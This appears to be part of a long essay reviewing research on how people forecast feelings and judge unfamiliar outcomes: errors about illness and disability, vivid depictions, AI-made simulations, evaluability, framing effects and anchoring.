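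In a recent study by Moeck and colleagues, 209 people spent a week predicting each evening how they would feel the next day and rating their current feelings up to nine times a day. Compared with those momentary ratings, their next-day forecasts were too high by about 3 points out of 100 for positive feelings and 6 for negative ones. People tended to be right about which days would be better or worse than usual. Forecasts for a whole week were about as accurate as the daily ones for positive feelings, but much less accurate for negative ones. People expected their negative feelings to average 39.7, but their momentary ratings averaged 23.7.

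That 16-point error halved when Moeck and colleagues compared the forecast with people's recollections, at the end of the week, of how it had felt. The two may agree better because people draw on memory for both. A researcher who checks forecasts only against recollections could therefore miss part of the error.

Each morning in a second study, 69 people chose the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. These errors are small, but the participants were predicting ordinary days, and they had already lived through thousands of them. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* exposed people to events in virtual reality, and they again predicted stronger emotions than they felt.

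People also underestimate some of their reactions, such as how much they will enjoy talking to strangers and how much it hurts to be left out. Other forecasts are accurate. After the September 11 attacks, Americans predicted very accurately how strongly they would feel about them up to seven years later. According to a theory that Buechel and colleagues proposed in 2017, people overestimate their reactions mostly to events that seem important, likely and close. A changed society would be important but would also seem remote and improbable, so it is unclear from the theory which way an evaluator will err. Correcting such forecasts by making them all milder would be a mistake.

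Many studies cannot show whether people's forecasts of their feelings are wrong, because they don't measure how people later feel. Rizeq (2024), in *Affective forecasting and psychopathology*, reviewed 24 studies of forecasting and mental disorders. Most of the evidence linked more severe symptoms to more intense forecasts, but ten of the studies measured only the forecasts, so the people in them who expected to feel terrible may have been right.

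### Illness and disability

Serious illness is the closest researchers have come to testing forecasts of a truly unfamiliar outcome. Healthy people in the dialysis study expected their mood on dialysis to be more than one point lower than patients' mood actually was, on a scale spanning four points. Happier Lives Institute cites Walsh and Ayton (2009), who found similar results for diabetes, asthma, haemophilia, epilepsy and kidney disease. People with one of these conditions rated their happiness at 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. Healthy people rated their own happiness at 6.3 and expected people with a condition to be at 3.9.

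Patients can misjudge the change too. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted that their quality of life would rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year of the operation, but it rose by 15.

Critics raise two objections to treating patients' ratings as correct. One is that patients may have forgotten what good health was like, which is a serious problem for any method that asks them to compare illness with health. After their operations, the transplant patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time, and so overstated how much the transplant had helped them. But forgetting cannot explain the moods in the dialysis study, because those patients reported how they felt when the device beeped and did not have to remember anything.

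The other objection, which Riis and colleagues could not rule out, is rescaling, in which patients come to use the same ratings for milder feelings. Mood ratings alone cannot distinguish rescaling from adaptation, in which an afternoon on dialysis really does become more enjoyable. Rescaling may explain some of the dialysis result, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the difference was 1.08 points, more than one step on a five-step scale.

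Healthy people underrate life with some conditions but not all. People whose paralysis is stable can spend much of the day thinking about other things, but people with depression or chronic pain often cannot. In a 2016 study that Happier Lives Institute cites, respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, when the reverse is more likely. A condition is also sometimes easier to live with when it is permanent, though a healthy evaluator would surely predict the opposite. Among patients whose bowel had been surgically diverted through an opening in the abdomen, those whose operation was irreversible were more satisfied with their lives than those whose operation could be reversed, perhaps because they had stopped waiting for the condition to end.

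### Improving the forecast

If focalism causes the error, evaluators should predict better after thinking about the rest of life in the imagined condition. The football diary tested this remedy, and the fans who completed it made smaller errors. However, with only 27 fans, the difference in error between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The diary also made people expect the game to matter less, which improves a forecast whenever the event turns out to matter little, and the study included no event that would have taken over the fans' week.

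In *Disability and Sunshine* (2005), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tested two ways to improve healthy people's predictions about life with paraplegia. One of them, asking people to consider the many other things that fill a life, did not raise their estimates of the quality of life with paraplegia. This may be because a healthy person who lists everyday activities soon thinks of some that paraplegia would make difficult, such as climbing stairs to a friend's apartment.

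The other remedy, an adaptation exercise, worked better. People recalled an upsetting experience from their past and considered how their feelings about it had changed with time. They then thought about how their feelings about being paraplegic might change. Afterward they gave higher estimates, closer to those that people with disabilities give of their own lives.

The exercise uses something evaluators know about themselves but tend not to apply. It also hints at the answer, because a person who has just described getting over a bad experience can guess that the researcher expects a higher number. For paraplegia, a higher number happens to be more accurate. But the exercise would presumably also raise estimates for depression, where people already expect too much adaptation, and so make them less accurate. A researcher therefore has to know how well people adapt to a condition before deciding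 whether to use the exercise, and a researcher who knows that could simply tell the evaluator how well people adapt.

Nobody has that knowledge about the low-jealousy society, but an evaluator could still use both remedies to check their own reasoning. They might describe an ordinary weekday there, including work and political arguments, and ask how they would feel about a friend's short mourning after ten years of seeing others do the same. If their judgment changes, they have learned that the original depended on imagining only the first day, though the new judgment may also be wrong.

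### Using someone else's reaction

In surrogation, people predict how an outcome will feel from someone else's reaction to it instead of simulating it themselves. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009) by having women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some women saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. When compared with the women's own ratings after the dates, the forecasts based only on another woman's rating had about half the average error. In a second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of their personality, and knowing one other student's reaction again helped more than knowing the evaluation itself.

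Even after the dates, most of the women thought that the photograph and profile would have given them a better forecast than surrogation did. The profile let them picture the man clearly, which felt like knowing him. Surrogation made their forecasts more accurate without making them confident in it, so an evaluator's confidence in a method is a poor guide to which method to use.

The experiments show that a single report can improve predictions considerably when conditions are favorable. All the participants were undergraduates at the same university, so their tastes were probably similar, and the other woman had rated the same man shortly before. Reports about illness are rarely so well matched. Still, even knowing someone with a condition may help. In research that Happier Lives Institute cites, people who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics are in a good mood 32% of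 the time, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 53%. The second group may differ in other ways, such as wanting to believe that someone they love is happy.

The timing of a surrogate's report also matters. Patients who had just had a colonoscopy judged its total pain mostly by the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly by how long it lasted. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with one less highly than people who still had one. Former patients have lived in both conditions, but they have to rely on memory for one of them. To predict how a condition feels, it is better to ask many people who have it now how they feel at the moment, including those for whom things went badly. The average for dialysis patients, for example, leaves out those who have died or are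 too ill to answer.

Surrogation is less useful when the outcome changes what people care about. Someone who became paraplegic five years ago may predict fairly accurately how a cyclist would feel five years after the same injury, but by then the cyclist may care about different things and no longer miss riding in the mountains.

When nobody has lived the outcome, evaluators have no first-hand report to use. They could ask people who have lived part of it, such as widows who recovered unusually quickly, but the speed-dating experiment did not measure how much accuracy surrogation loses when the surrogate's situation only partly resembles the outcome. A novelist or an AI system could write a convincing first-person account of life in the low-jealousy society, but evaluators would then be relying on another simulation rather than on anyone's experience.

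## Vivid descriptions, images and simulated experience

A novelist, a filmmaker or an AI system could turn the two paragraphs about the low-jealousy society into a vivid depiction that evaluators can react to. On Brandt's and Railton's definitions, a fully informed person grasps the facts vividly, so such a depiction might seem to bring an ordinary evaluator closer to that ideal, but it might also sway them toward its maker's views.

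### Vivid texts, vivid images and strong feelings

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes the usual definition of vivid information, from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, as "emotionally interesting, concrete and imagery-provoking," and close to the reader in time, in space or through the senses. This definition covers the text, the mental image a reader forms from it and the emotion the reader feels, and any of these can be vivid without the others. A kidney specialist can read a concrete account of a dialysis session, picture the needle exactly and feel nothing. A newly diagnosed patient may panic at the words "kidney failure" without picturing anything.

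Experimenters can directly change only the text or film they present. If a more concrete text doesn't change readers' judgments, the readers may not have formed an image, they may have formed one without being moved by it, or they may have been moved without changing their judgments.

### How imagining arouses emotion

The best-known evidence that mental images arouse emotion is a 2005 study by Emily Holmes and Andrew Mathews. They gave people descriptions of unpleasant events and asked half the people to imagine each event and the other half to think about what the words meant. According to *Psychotherapy and Social Change*, anxiety rose more in the group that imagined the events. *Emotional Mental Imagery as Simulation of Reality* explains that this comparison improved on an earlier experiment, in which the verbal group had only repeated the words and so might have felt less emotion because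 they were not thinking about the content.

Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) compared 22 people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, with 24 people who can. Participants sat in a dark room and read frightening stories a phrase at a time while electrodes measured their skin conductance, which rises with fear. Skin conductance rose in the comparison group but stayed nearly flat in the aphantasic group. Both groups reacted to frightening photographs, so the aphantasic participants were capable of fear. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports the same pattern for empathy, which is correlated with imagery ability when people read a description but not when they look at a picture.

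Two evaluators with the same values may react differently to the same leaflet about dialysis because one is better at visualizing what it describes. Photographs would reduce that difference.

Not every study finds that images have this effect. In *Worry in imagery and verbal form*, people were equally anxious after worrying in images and in words, but they rated their mood only afterward, so the study may have missed a difference. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) studied a therapy technique in which people overcome a fear by imagining what they fear. They concluded that thinking about the feared thing was enough, even for people who could not picture it.

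Stronger emotion would not necessarily improve these judgments. Healthy people in the dialysis study already expected to feel far worse on dialysis than patients actually felt, and seeing a close-up of the needle probably would not have corrected that expectation.

### Whether vivid writing changes judgments

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness on judgment was "weak if existent at all." In 1988, Collins and colleagues suggested why people still believe in the effect. Their participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those who received vivid messages changed their own attitudes no more than those who received plain ones.

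Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis is more favorable. They combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, mostly students, who had received either a vivid or a plain version of a message. They measured the effect as

d = (average with the vivid message − average with the plain message) / standard deviation

and found d = 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. With a d of 0.31, about 62% of the people who got the vivid message would score above the average for the plain one, compared with 50% if vividness made no difference. After Blondé and Girandola removed outlying studies, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

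Even these estimates may be too high. Blondé and Girandola excluded experiments that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the averages, which would tend to remove small effects. The remaining results were also lopsided, as they would be if journals had rejected null findings, although a statistical test for this narrowly missed significance and Blondé and Girandola think such bias unlikely.

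The effect on attitudes was larger for positive topics than for negative ones. Blondé and Girandola take this to mean that vividness strengthens whatever impression the information already gives, good or bad. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reached a similar conclusion from experiments decades earlier. Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, proposed instead that vivid details help when they fit the message's theme and distract when they do not. Their explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis found no evidence for it across 31 studies.

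All of this research measures whether people came to agree with a message. Agreeing can make an evaluator's judgment less accurate, so even a large effect of vividness on agreement would not show that it makes judgments more accurate.

The best-known example of the power of vivid detail is the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to a particular person in need than to a larger number of people described only by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found an effect of zero with a narrow margin of error.

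In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tested whether people offer more money when they can identify a victim. In one experiment, people read an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children and said how much they would give. Those who also saw a photograph of one of the children offered $64 on average, compared with $73 among those who didn't, a difference well within chance. In another, some people read about "Laura," aged four, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. People who read details like these felt more sympathy and distress but did not offer more money. In an appeal for childhood cancer treatment, a personal letter from bereaved parents produced smaller offers than a description of the hospital's work.

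The donations were hypothetical, and people might behave differently with their own money. Still, the experiments show that a description can arouse emotion without changing the decision. Moche and colleagues also found that people offered more if they rated their feelings before deciding than if they rated them afterward. A questionnaire that first asks overseers how a scenario makes them feel could have the same effect.

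Asking people to imagine something can also change how likely it seems. In 1985, Sherman and colleagues had students read about a fictitious disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others read about harder ones, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also tried to imagine having it thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely if they were hard to imagine. The students who struggled to imagine the disease apparently took that difficulty as evidence that they were unlikely to catch it.

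If the same thing happens with unfamiliar outcomes, telling evaluators to try harder to imagine the low-jealousy society could backfire. They might fail to picture a marriage without jealousy, conclude that no such marriage could last, and reject the society as impossible, even though they were supposed to assume it exists. With a film, they wouldn't have to imagine the society themselves, but the film might make an unworkable society look workable.

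### Showing instead of telling

Some of the strongest evidence that showing people an outcome helps them judge it comes from economics. People usually demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and economists suspect that part of this gap arises because people find the quantities hard to judge. Bateman and colleagues (2009) asked people to choose between schemes for changing how an area of land was used. Some saw the changes as numbers in a table, and others saw them in a virtual-reality model of the landscape. The gap between how people valued gains and losses was significantly smaller in the virtual-reality group, and that group's choices were less erratic.

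The smaller gap between how people value gaining and losing a wood means their answers are more consistent. They probably also understand the question better, since few people know what twenty hectares looks like. The smaller gap is weaker evidence that their answers are more accurate. Some people may really mind losing a wood more than they would enjoy gaining one, and a method that shrinks the gap could be hiding that preference.

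Doctors have tested videos on the harder question of what care people would want at the end of life. Volandes and colleagues (2009) read 200 older people a description of advanced dementia. About half then watched a two-minute video of a woman with the disease. She does not respond when her daughters talk to her, and someone feeds her by hand. El-Jawahri and colleagues (2010) ran a similar trial with 50 patients who had malignant brain tumors, using a video of the treatments they were choosing between.

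| Trial and result | Description only | Description and video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dementia: chose comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Dementia: changed their choice within six weeks | 29% | 6% |
| Brain tumor: chose comfort care | 22% | 91% |
| Brain tumor: chose life-prolonging care | 26% | 0% |

These effects are much larger than those of vivid writing. People who saw the dementia video also did better on questions about the disease, so they had probably learned something. Many people have never seen anyone with advanced dementia, and the phrase "unable to communicate" may not tell them much.

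But the drop from 29% to 6% shows that the video made choices steadier, which a memorable but misleading video would also do. The dementia video can accurately show that the patient does not answer her daughters, but it cannot show what her afternoon is like for her, which she cannot describe. Healthy people who watched a video of a dialysis session might likewise see the tubes and the chair but miss the rest of the patient's week, which they already tend to neglect. The effects also look smaller outside the clinic. In a trial published in 2020 and covering 360 American nursing homes, a program of such videos did not significantly reduce transfers to hospital, although staff showed a video to only about a fifth of the residents concerned.

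In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to vote on a plan to add bike lanes, trees and benches to a street and remove parking. Half read text with still images, and the other half got the same facts from a narrated 360-degree video that led them along the street. When asked what they remembered, people who saw the video wrote an average of 22 words, compared with 16 for the readers, and recalled more figures correctly. In a later conversation with a chatbot, 63% of the video group named someone who would benefit from the new street, compared with 44% of the readers.

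When recalling the part about trees, however, readers were more likely to mention the lost parking, while people who had seen the video dwelt on the environmental benefits. The video had also included the lost parking, but it seems that trees are easier to show than missing parking spaces. Approval was 97% with the video and 95% with text, which left almost no room for the format to affect the vote. Hausladen and colleagues cite a similar result from a real ballot with 1,302 voters on the design of a park. People who saw the designs in an immersive display remembered more, but no more accurately, and they were no more confident in their decision. The outcome of the vote did not change.

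The materials in the street experiment, modeled on the city's documents, also left out the cost. Many participants asked the chatbot whether their taxes would go up. A tax increase is harder to show in a picture of a street than to state in a leaflet.

Pictures can change opinions even on more contested issues. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) had Americans read about an ambitious public transport bill and look at photographs of familiar streets. Participants then saw either a short text about how each street would change, a simple cartoon of the change, or a realistic AI-generated picture of it. On a scale from 1 to 10, average support for the bill was 5.4 with text, 6.0 with cartoons and 6.4 with realistic pictures. Among Republicans, the realistic pictures raised support from 3.7 to 4.8, but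 the cartoons did not raise it. A second experiment with different pictures replicated the main result, and participants who saw the realistic pictures also expected the bill to improve their own lives more.

These people may have been correcting a real failure of imagination, since someone who has always driven down a six-lane road may struggle to picture it with trees and trams. But Dubey and colleagues set out to increase support, and their pictures showed the bill working as intended. No group saw a half-empty tram in the rain or a shop that had lost its customers. The researchers also note that the pictures differed from the cartoons in color and other ways that might have affected the ratings. In a commentary on the study, *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether it matters who makes an image and why. They mention a photograph of flames coming out of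 a kitchen tap, which turned people in several countries against shale gas. That photograph works in the same way as the pictures of car-free streets, but it reduces support instead of increasing it.

### Letting people experience a simulation

Research on gambling shows a problem with letting evaluators learn about an outcome by exploring a simulation. People who sample a gamble's results can make different choices from people who read its probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people choices such as a certain 3 points or a 10% chance of 32 points. Some read the probabilities, while others pressed buttons on a screen to see sample results, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. In this example, 48% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled it. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience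 gap. In a later meta-analysis, it averaged about 10 percentage points and was larger for choices between a gamble and a sure thing, like this one.

People who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than their probability warrants. One reason is simply that they haven't seen many. Participants typically sampled about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per option. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is

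0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so nearly half of such people would have no idea that the gamble could pay 32. Reading the probability has its own problem, because people often give a small stated probability too much weight.

An evaluator who spent a simulated month in the low-jealousy society would have about a 92% chance of missing something that happens to each resident on one random day a year. They would learn its daily routines well but might leave before anyone died. The designer could add a death, but the evaluator's sense of how often people die there would then depend on the designer. Rare disasters may matter most in judging a society, so evaluators should also read the figures on how often they happen.

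AI systems can now produce such simulations easily. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them, and suggests phrases as they continue the story. They tested it in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing about the topic with the system, others read an expert's story about it, and the rest used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

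| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

"Closeness" here means how relevant and imaginable people found the issue in their own lives. Part of the difference between the personal stories and the expert's story on science funding could come from their plots, since the expert's story was about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, while the personal stories were about waiting 14 months for a specialist.

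While writing about an ordinary evening, some participants realized that their card payments and navigation depended on satellites. Here the depiction corrected neglect, because the dependence is real and a bare description had not brought it to mind. Others complained that the story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable." These complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where the effect on opinions was larger, so doubts about the story evidently didn't prevent it from changing opinions. In two cases, the system added false personal details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

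In the science-funding experiment, the stories had almost no effect on the opinions of people who already knew the topic fairly well. Among those who knew little about it, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people with less settled views are easier to persuade. An evaluator judging an unfamiliar outcome is in that position, and also has the least knowledge to help them notice that a story is slanted.

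The idea extends to personal choices. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, built a system that lets people choosing between two options talk to artificially aged versions of themselves, one for each option. They can also talk to a future self who took a third option proposed by the system. These conversations resemble surrogation, except that the avatar's contentment is a language model's prediction.

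Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, want researchers to use simulated futures more, in formats from short texts to virtual reality, so that societies can anticipate a technology before it is too late to steer it. They acknowledge that psychologists normally check whether a laboratory result predicts behavior in the real world, but that the futures in these studies do not exist yet and may never exist. The check eventually becomes possible for some technologies. Their surveys about driverless cars began in 2016, and by 2024 passengers in San Francisco could take a driverless taxi.

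### Two accurate films of the low-jealousy society

The main objection to all these methods is that whoever makes a depiction decides what is vivid in it, and requiring accuracy does not solve this. For example, two directors could each film the widow in the low-jealousy society on the fifteenth day after her husband's death, when her two weeks of mourning are over. Both could keep strictly to the two paragraphs and still make different things vivid.

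In one film, she hums as she takes his shirts out of the wardrobe and packs them for charity. A neighbor asks how she is, and she says "Fine, thank you," and obviously means it. At night she lies down in the middle of the bed and falls asleep within minutes.

In the other, she has breakfast with her grandson and tells him how his grandfather once set fire to the porridge. They laugh until he gets hiccups. She goes to work, comes home, waters the tomatoes her husband planted and sleeps soundly.

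The films could show the same woman on the same day, but viewers of the first will probably think that she hardly loved her husband, and viewers of the second that she loved him and has recovered. The two paragraphs do not specify how much she loved him, so viewers fill in an answer based on the film they saw and then judge the society by it. One group might therefore say "worse" and the other "better" without disagreeing about the value of grief.

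An editor could combine the two films, but would still have to decide which scene comes last. A bigger problem is that neither film shows our own society, which evaluators are comparing with the low-jealousy one. A third film could show a widow in our society, awake at four in the morning eight months after the funeral. It would also be accurate, and it would make the low-jealousy society look much more attractive. Evaluators who see only films of the other society must picture their own from memory, so their judgments may depend on whether they have been widowed.

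A film has to show ordinary activities such as breakfast and work, which a written description of what is different about the society can leave out. Films might therefore reduce focalism, as the football fans' diary was meant to. But a film also has to show details the text doesn't specify, such as a face, a kitchen and a way of speaking, and viewers may like or dislike the society because of them.

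### Balancing and checking depictions

Defenders of vivid methods can reply that plain text is no more neutral than vivid depictions. For example, writing that a man "sulks" after his partner leaves him makes him seem childish. They propose showing evaluators opposing depictions of each outcome and, where possible, checking the depictions against reports from people who have experienced that outcome.

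Showing evaluators equal numbers of good and bad stories about each option can mislead them when the options have different success rates. Ubel, Jepson and Baron (2001) asked people to imagine they had chest pain from heart disease and to choose between bypass surgery, which they were told works for 75% of patients, and a less invasive procedure that works for 50%. Everyone read the same percentages, but two groups read different patient stories. One group read a story from one satisfied and one dissatisfied patient for each treatment, which made the treatments seem equally successful, and only 30% chose surgery. In the other group, the stories matched the success rates, with three satisfied surgery patients for each dissatisfied one, and 44% chose surgery. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel later found that a diagram of the success rates reduced the influence of unrepresentative stories.

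A fair set of stories therefore has to reflect how often each kind of experience occurs. For dialysis, researchers could choose patients at random and film them at random times, just as patients were prompted on handheld devices to report their mood. They could then test whether healthy people who watch the film predict patients' reported moods more accurately than those who only read a description. The video trials on end-of-life care and the experiments on streets and satellites measured what people chose, remembered or supported, but did not include a test of this kind.

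Nobody knows how many widows in the low-jealousy society are like the one in the first film, so no set of films can be representative. Researchers can still find out how much the choice of film matters. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which describes a platform for making survey images with AI, warns that if everyone sees the same image of an option, any oddity in it becomes a systematic error. It suggests making several versions of each image and assigning them at random, so that researchers can estimate how much of the variation in responses comes from the image.

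If twenty accurate films of the society led evaluators to nearly the same verdict, that verdict would at least not depend on one director's choices. If half the films led to "better" and half to "worse," the researchers would know that the verdicts depended on how each film presented the society. The films would need to come from directors who disagree about the society, because twenty versions from a single AI model could all share the same slant.

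## Evaluability, framing and insensitivity to scale

Exact numbers, like films, can skew a judgment. Suppose the description of the low-jealousy society also states that partners there commit 90 serious assaults per 100,000 residents each year. Most readers have no idea whether 90 is a lot. They do know roughly how long people mourn, so the widow's fortnight of mourning will probably count for more in their verdict, even if they care far more about assault.

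### Numbers without a reference point

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, calls an attribute hard to evaluate when people cannot tell how good a given value is without a comparison. He asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary. One group read about two dictionaries, two other groups read about one each, and everyone said how much they would pay.

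| Average price offered | Dictionary A: 10,000 entries, like new | Dictionary B: 20,000 entries, torn cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but a torn cover is obviously a defect, so students who saw only one dictionary priced it mainly by its cover. Students who saw both could tell that B had twice as many entries, and they offered more for it. The $4 gap between the groups that saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between separate and joint evaluation was highly significant.

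*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a more direct test of whether missing knowledge causes the reversal. Students priced CD players that differed in how many discs they held and how much they distorted the sound. Students who saw only one player offered $256 for one that held 20 discs with 0.01% distortion, and $212 for one that held 5 discs with 0.003%. Other students also saw only one player, but were told that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. This information reversed the order, with students offering $177 for the 20-disc player and $222 for the 5-disc player.

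Different reference points help by different amounts. In another experiment, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 after reading her score on a foreign exam. All of them knew that higher scores were better.

| What else students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
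| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones, but they rated 1,300 and 1,400 almost the same. Only students who knew the range gave clearly different ratings to all four scores.

The assault figure should work the same way. An evaluator who learns that the rate at home is 300 can tell that 90 is good. To judge how good it is, they also need to know the rates in the safest and most violent countries.

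Hsee and Zhang's *General Evaluability Theory* (2010) adds that people can judge some attributes without any comparison or training. Anyone who walks into a cold house knows that it is cold. People lose this advantage when they read about an attribute instead of experiencing it. An American who reads that homes in some society average 12 degrees Celsius may not realize that they are uncomfortable.

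### What side-by-side comparison exaggerates

Showing evaluators both societies together would give every number in the description a reference point, but it can also make small differences look important. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Students who compared several possible results predicted an average happiness of 3.3 on a nine-point scale if 80 people bought the book and 8.5 if 240 did. Students who considered only one result, and so had no reason to compare 80 sales with 240, predicted averages of 7.1 for 80 buyers and 7.9 for 240.

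Hsee and Zhang argue that people often choose by comparing options but then live with only one of them. A buyer who visits a 3,000-square-foot house and a 4,000-square-foot one notices the difference in size, but someone living in the smaller house seldom thinks about the larger one. Hsee and Zhang expect comparison to exaggerate differences less when the options differ in kind, such as an interesting job and a tedious one. Anvari and colleagues replicated the poem experiment in 2021, but their results across the paper's two experiments were mixed. Nobody in the poem experiment had actually sold a book, so it compares two ways of imagining success and cannot show which is closer to the real feeling.

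Whether an evaluator should compare the societies depends on what the numbers measure. If people in the low-jealousy society had slightly smaller homes, judging that society alone would probably give a better idea of how little they mind. But the evaluator should compare assault rates, because separate evaluation tends to hide differences such as 90 versus 110 per 100,000. Most residents would never notice that difference, but it matters to the 20 additional victims.

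### Framing effects and their replication record

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), people chose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One program had a certain result, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. About 70% chose the certain program when its result was described as 200 people saved, but only about 20% did when the same result was described as 400 deaths. Either choice is reasonable, but it should not depend on the wording.

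The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that 36 research teams repeated the experiment for a 2014 project and found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. In the fall of 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans about rules for reopening during the COVID pandemic, expecting a real disease to make them think harder. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance. His wording may also have reduced the difference, because he wrote that the certain option would save "200 of those 600 people," which makes the other 400 easier to notice. However, most of the 11 other estimates he collected from that year were at least as large as the 2014 figure.

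Critics have suspected that the original wording misleads people because "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to everyone else. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, report that the effect persists with more precise wording. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 18 combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions and concluded that omissions explain part of the effect. The follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed this with 1,697 people but found that some of the effect remained when both wordings gave all the good and bad results. Complete descriptions are therefore worth writing, but they don't guarantee answers unaffected by framing.

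Reference points do not seem to reduce framing effects. In two experiments, *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026) found that a reference point made people more sensitive to the size of a number but no less biased by positive or negative wording. An evaluator who knows the normal assault rate could still react differently to "99.9% of residents are safe from assault this year" and "one resident in a thousand will be assaulted."

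Changing the order in which people consider reasons is more promising. According to query theory, a wording leads people to think first of reasons for one option, and those early reasons make it harder to think of reasons for the other. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) found that manipulating this order reduced the average framing effect from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. A researcher could ask evaluators who read about assaults prevented to start by listing what is bad about the outcome. This should bring the two groups' answers closer together, but the researcher would still not know whether they had converged on the right judgment.

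### Orderly answers at an arbitrary level

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever is in front of them, instead of reporting one they already had. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed how orderly a constructed preference can look. The researchers offered business students products such as wine, books and computer equipment. The students first said whether they would buy each item at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a Côtes du Rhône, while those in the highest fifth offered $27.91.

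The students still priced better products higher than worse ones. An economist who saw only one student's prices would find nothing odd about them, because their order made sense and an irrelevant number, or anchor, affected only their overall level.

Later research suggests that random anchors have weaker effects than this. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early experiments. Offerman and Ioannidis (2020) found no effect in a large sample when the anchor was plainly uninformative. But Maniadis also found stronger effects for non-random anchors, which are a bigger concern for questionnaires. Evaluators have less reason to ignore the example rating in the instructions, or the first price an interviewer mentions, than an obviously irrelevant number such as their social security number.

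Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, offer a model of why valuations can be both unstable and orderly. A person who is unsure how much an option is worth combines an impression of it, s, with the value they would expect of such options in general, m:

estimated value = λs + (1 − λ)m

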